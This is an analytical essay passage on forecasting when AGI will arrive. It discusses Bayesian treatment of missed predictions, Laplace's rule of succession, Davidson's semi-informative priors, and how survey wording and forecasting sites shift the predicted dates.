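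Revenue is a useful check because a company can't raise it by training its models on the test answers. Forecasters in the 2025 survey underestimated it by almost half, which is evidence that progress was faster than expected outside the tests too. But high revenue can come from a few very popular uses, such as programming. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that AI assistants that book trips and order meals would struggle to find regular users that year.

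### Whether errors about tests carry over to AGI

The MATH forecasters predicted a date about three years too late. Whether that error justifies moving AGI forecasts a few years earlier depends on why it occurred and how each forecaster arrived at the AGI date.

Suppose a forecaster in 2021 thought AGI needed two abilities, and expected AI to match expert mathematicians in 2032 and to learn on the job as well as people do in 2036. If AI then matches the mathematicians in 2026, the first date was six years too late, but AGI still can't arrive until AI can also learn on the job. The forecaster should change the 2036 date only if the cause of the error also affects learning on the job. Steinhardt attributed much of the improvement in 2023 to larger models trained on more data. A forecaster who had underestimated the effect of larger models should expect other abilities that improve with size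 to arrive sooner, but has less reason to expect the same of learning on the job.

Forecasters' results also suggest that short-range accuracy is weakly connected to beliefs about when AGI will arrive. In the 2025 survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted test scores about as accurately as people who expected it later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI. The tournament result is less direct evidence because it concerns risk rather than the date of AGI.

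Two people could agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades, while Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a median of around 2031. According to Epoch AI, they differed mainly over how much a high score shows about progress towards AGI, and further scores alone can't settle that.

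Failed claims that AI could never do something are more informative. If a forecaster expected AGI to be far off because language models couldn't learn everyday physics from text or solve olympiad problems, that reason no longer holds, and the forecaster needs another one to keep the same date. A forecaster who cited the difficulty of continual learning has had much less to check, because there is no comparable series of forecasts and results for how well a system keeps learning over a year of work.

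## What failed predictions imply about present ones

A missed deadline is much better evidence about the person who set it than about when AGI will arrive. The deadlines that Simon, Minsky and Good set all passed without human-level AI, which is much more reason to doubt their forecasting than to doubt Hassabis's date of 2028 or 2029. LeCun, however, used past failures as a reason to doubt new announcements of AGI.

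### What a missed deadline is evidence of

Suppose one person thinks AGI will arrive in 2030 and another thinks it will arrive in 2080. Both expect every earlier deadline to pass without it, so Simon's failure counts against neither of them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if AGI comes in 2030) / (chance of the evidence if AGI comes in 2080)

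Nobody had built AGI by late 2026. The probability of that is 1 whether AGI arrives in 2030 or in 2080, so it doesn't change the odds between those two dates, however many predicted deadlines have been missed.

When the early dates pass without AGI, all the later ones become more likely. Someone in 1956 might have given a 40% chance to AGI by 2026, 30% to AGI between 2027 and 2050, and 30% to a later date or never. With the first possibility gone, the other two rise to 50% each.

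The record is also bound to look one-sided, because nobody can show that a predicted date is too late until AGI arrives. LeCun's phrase "systematically wrong" would therefore fit the record even if most predicted dates turn out to be too late.

Failed predictions are better evidence about the forecasters than about when AGI will arrive. Suppose a careful forecaster announces that AGI is less than five years away 80% of the time when that is true and 10% of the time when it is false, while an enthusiast always announces it, whether or not it is true. Suppose also that a listener gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within five years, then hears the announcement from someone who is equally likely to be either kind of forecaster. The listener should raise that chance only to about 15%.

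Suppose the five years pass without AGI. A careful forecaster had only a 10% chance of making this false prediction, while an enthusiast was certain to make it, so the chance that this forecaster is careful falls from 50% to 9%. If the same person makes the same prediction again, the listener should raise their estimate of the chance of AGI only from 10% to 10.6%.

More false alarms would bring the figure closer to 10% but never below it. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever somebody makes toast is useless as a warning, but its false alarms aren't evidence that the house can't catch fire. The listener's estimate should fall below 10% only if there is evidence about AI itself, or if the forecaster is more likely to announce AGI when it is far away than when it is close.

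How much one forecaster's failures should make us distrust another depends on what the two have in common. Musk's missed dates are a good reason to ignore his next one, and a weaker reason to ignore Hassabis, who uses different arguments but also runs an AI company. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The researchers who answer surveys today therefore come from a field that has not been continuously optimistic.

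### The base rate since 1956

A listener who ignores the enthusiasts still needs a starting figure like the 10% above. One way to get it is to count the years of failure. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of N days. His rule of succession puts the chance that it will rise tomorrow at (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if the record contained one extra sunrise and one extra failure. AGI is the reverse case, with n years of failure and no success:

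chance of AGI next year = 1 / (n + 2)

chance of AGI in the next m years = m / (n + m + 1)

If we count from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, AGI has failed to arrive for 70 years. The rule then gives a 1/72 (1.4%) chance that it arrives next year and a 10/81 (12%) chance that it arrives in the next ten years. The chance that it arrives before 2034, LeCun's original minimum, is about 9%. The cumulative chance reaches 50% in 2097.

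The long record of failure greatly lowers the short-term probability. In 1966, after only ten years of failure, the rule would have given 48% for the next ten. This doesn't contradict the argument about 2030 and 2080. The rule makes 2030 about 2.8 times as likely as 2080, and it would have given the same ratio in 1956. The failures since then have only ruled out the early years, which had nearly all the probability.

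Laplace's rule of succession gives too high a chance of success when research has only just begun. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten, which is much bolder than anything Simon said in 1957. Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) applied the rule to the record up to 2020 and got a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson considered this too high, because the rule assumes that the first year of research had an even chance of success, which nobody should have believed.

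### Counting research instead of years

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He replaced the 50% with a first-year chance based on comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He favoured a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. In his preferred version, if the first-year chance is 1/X, the chance after n years of failure is

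chance of AGI next year = 1 / (n + X)

Laplace's rule sets X to 2, which means a 1 in 2 chance of success in the first year. With X = 300, the yearly chance falls only from 0.33% in 1956 to 0.27% today. Seventy years of failure change it little because the model gave quick success a low probability from the start. Davidson therefore concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. In his framework, giving AGI by 2036 a probability much below 5% implies that AGI looked likely to take hundreds or thousands of years even before research began.

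The answer also depends on what counts as an attempt. The pace of research varies from year to year, so Davidson also counted percentage increases in the total work of AI researchers and in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems. Both were growing fast, which means more attempts in the coming years.

Suppose computing power has doubled 40 times since 1956 and will double another 15 times in the next ten years. Counted in years, the next decade adds 10 attempts to 70. Counted in doublings, it adds 15 to 40, and Laplace's rule gives 27% instead of 12%. Davidson's own figures, with his more cautious starting assumptions, show a similar effect:

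| What counts as an attempt | AGI by 2036, low first-attempt chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researchers' work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall estimate, he chose weights by intuition, giving 30% to each of the three methods and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then lowered the weight of any version that had predicted AGI sooner, because AGI had not yet arrived. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other assumptions he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% for 2036.

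Davidson also tried a version in which AGI needs several separate achievements, as on LeCun's list. That lowered the chance of success in the first few decades but made little difference to the figure for 2036, because he made no assumption about how many achievements are already complete.

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains Davidson's model, called the model "useless" because research has no clear first attempt that could be given a sensible probability. Davidson answers this kind of objection by saying that the attempts needn't be real because they are only a way of spreading probability over the total amount of research AGI might require. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but the choice of starting probability is still just as subjective.

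The model deliberately leaves out a great deal. Davidson imagined someone isolated since 1956 who heard each year only how much research had been done and that AGI did not exist yet. That person would know nothing about ChatGPT or later models. To raise their estimate from 8% to 50%, they would need evidence that is 11.5 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. Someone who thinks language models can develop into AGI may well find the progress since 2021 that convincing. LeCun thinks language models are a dead end, so he would expect much of the same progress even if AGI were decades away.

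### What surveys and forecasting sites say now

AI Impacts, which runs the longest modern series of surveys, asks people who recently published at leading AI conferences when high-level machine intelligence will be possible, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the year by which respondents gave this a 50% chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 respondents gave it a 10% chance by 2027.

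AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, and the date had moved to 2042. But Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) (in Hungarian) reports that the researchers answered in December 2024, so their answers predate GPT-5 and everything after it. Only about 10% of those invited replied. AI Impacts also thinks the survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

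The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts from a panel of both groups. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

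News reports can easily omit the condition attached to a forecast. If experts give AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. The experts' conditional estimate rises to 75% by 2065, so their overall estimate would reach 50% in about 2057. This date is approximate because the medians for the two questions may come from different people.

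Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. In July 2026, they forecast "weakly general" AI for August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters, and the first general AI system for October 2032, based on about 1,900. Anyone can join Metaculus, so its users are probably more interested in AI than most researchers in other fields. Its questions also depend on specific tests instead of every human task.

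| Forecast | When people answered | Sample | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | June to August 2022 | 738 researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 researchers | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 researchers | The same | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April and May 2026 | Panel of AI experts | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
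| Forecasting Research Institute | April and May 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | About 1,800 users | "Weakly general" AI passes a set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | About 1,900 users | The first general AI passes a harder set | October 2032 |

In a smaller poll from October 2026, a larger share of respondents thought AGI was close or already here. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) (in Romanian) reports that the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that matches a well-educated person at a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22% said it already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% in three to five. Yet 52% thought AGI required a fundamental discovery, so at least 18% must have believed both that it requires one and that it already exists or is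 at most five years away. With so few respondents, the exact shares mean little, but the answers show that people can agree with LeCun that an idea is missing and still reject his timeline of a decade.

### How wording moves the date by decades

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys also estimate when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. If machines can do every task, they can do every job made up of those tasks, so this date shouldn't be later than the date for tasks. In 2023 it was 2116, 69 years later. In the December 2024 answers, the gap was still 56 years.

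Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for all occupations than for every task. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop salespeople and AI researchers, and to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon may make people more cautious than reading the phrase "every task". Respondents were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but only in the question about tasks.

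The format of the question affects forecasts even when the goal is the same. Half the respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group. The researchers also asked people how far their own field had come towards human level since they started, then extrapolated that rate of progress.

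| How the 2023 survey asked | Years until human level |
|---|---|
| Every task, naming a year for each probability | 17 |
| Own field, extending past progress | 19 |
| Every task, both formats combined | 24 |
| Every task, giving a probability for each period | 34 |
| Every occupation | 93 |

These answers come from the same survey, so a headline could truthfully use any of them. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations and reporting a range instead of one year. Its suggested summary gives a 20% chance that full automation is possible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range covers most of the disagreement, but combining the answers doesn't explain why they contradict each other.

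An early survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had a different wording problem. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which *Introducing LEAP* first reported as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would happen.

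An expected share of votes isn't a probability. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", nobody would expect that scenario to win. If they thought there was a 46% chance that half the panel would choose it and a 54% chance that nobody would, the expected share would still be 23%. After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute changed its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

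The choices offered may also have influenced the answers. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030, with occasional human help, so anyone as sceptical about robots as LeCun had no slower option. The 2026 question about AGI avoids the voting mistake because it asks for the chance that more than half the panel agrees AGI exists, which is a definite event.

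### Whether the date keeps receding

The December 2024 survey put human-level AI 18 years away, and the 2026 panel's conditional dates are 24 years away for experts and 21 for superforecasters. All three fall within the 16 to 25 years that was so common in Armstrong and Sotala's collection. But a single forecast can't show whether the date is receding. That requires comparing answers to the same question at different times:

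movement per year = change in the predicted year / years between the forecasts

A result of 1 means the forecaster always puts AGI the same number of years away. A result of 0 means the forecaster has kept the same date, and a negative result means the forecaster has moved it earlier.

| Forecast | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Movement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | In 1959: about 1979 | In 1970: about 1994 | +1.4 |
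| Laplace's rule | In 1966: 1977 | In 2026: 2097 | +2 |
| AI Impacts, every task | In 2016: 2061 | In 2022: 2060 | −0.2 |
| AI Impacts, every task | In 2022: 2060 | In 2024: 2042 | −9 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | In 2016: 2136 | In 2022: 2164 | +4.7 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | In 2022: 2164 | In 2024: 2098 | −33 |

The forecast date for AI to be able to do every task doesn't fit the old pattern. Over eight years, the expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. The forecast date for AI to be able to automate every occupation moved later until 2022 and then sharply earlier, so the two forecasts have shown the same trend only since ChatGPT's release.

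Forecasting sites and individual forecasters have been less steady. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked forecasters who had given at least two dates for the automation of most purely cognitive work. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Amodei, Kokotajlo, Lifland and the Metaculus community moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. FutureSearch, which sells forecasting tools, chose whom to include and admits that some forecasters used rather different definitions.

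Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus's estimates of the time until AGI have fallen from about 50 years to about five, even on questions that include robotics. They think the general shift is more convincing because surveys, forecasting sites and models based on computing power all show it. But these methods are less independent than they sound, since the people using them all saw the same new AI systems. A predicted date that has moved closer can also move away again. Good moved his date a year earlier between 1959 and 1962, then postponed it by 16 years.

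Forecasters can be right to keep predicting the same wait for AGI. If it depends on an insight that is equally likely to appear each year, the expected wait doesn't shrink as time passes, just as a radioactive atom that has survived for a century is no closer to decaying. A forecaster might have said every year since 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving within the next 20 years. If that were right, there would have been about a 9% chance of 70 years passing without it. That is a reason to suspect the estimate was too short, but not an overwhelming one.

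FutureSearch adds that forecasters who can predict which way they will next move their date should move it now. The 2042 date needs this correction because the researchers who gave it had not seen two years of results that have since led many forecasters to expect AGI sooner. If AI Impacts asked them again at the end of 2026 and they answered 2044, they would still be placing human-level AI 18 years away. An answer of 2042 or earlier would mean the wait had continued to shrink.
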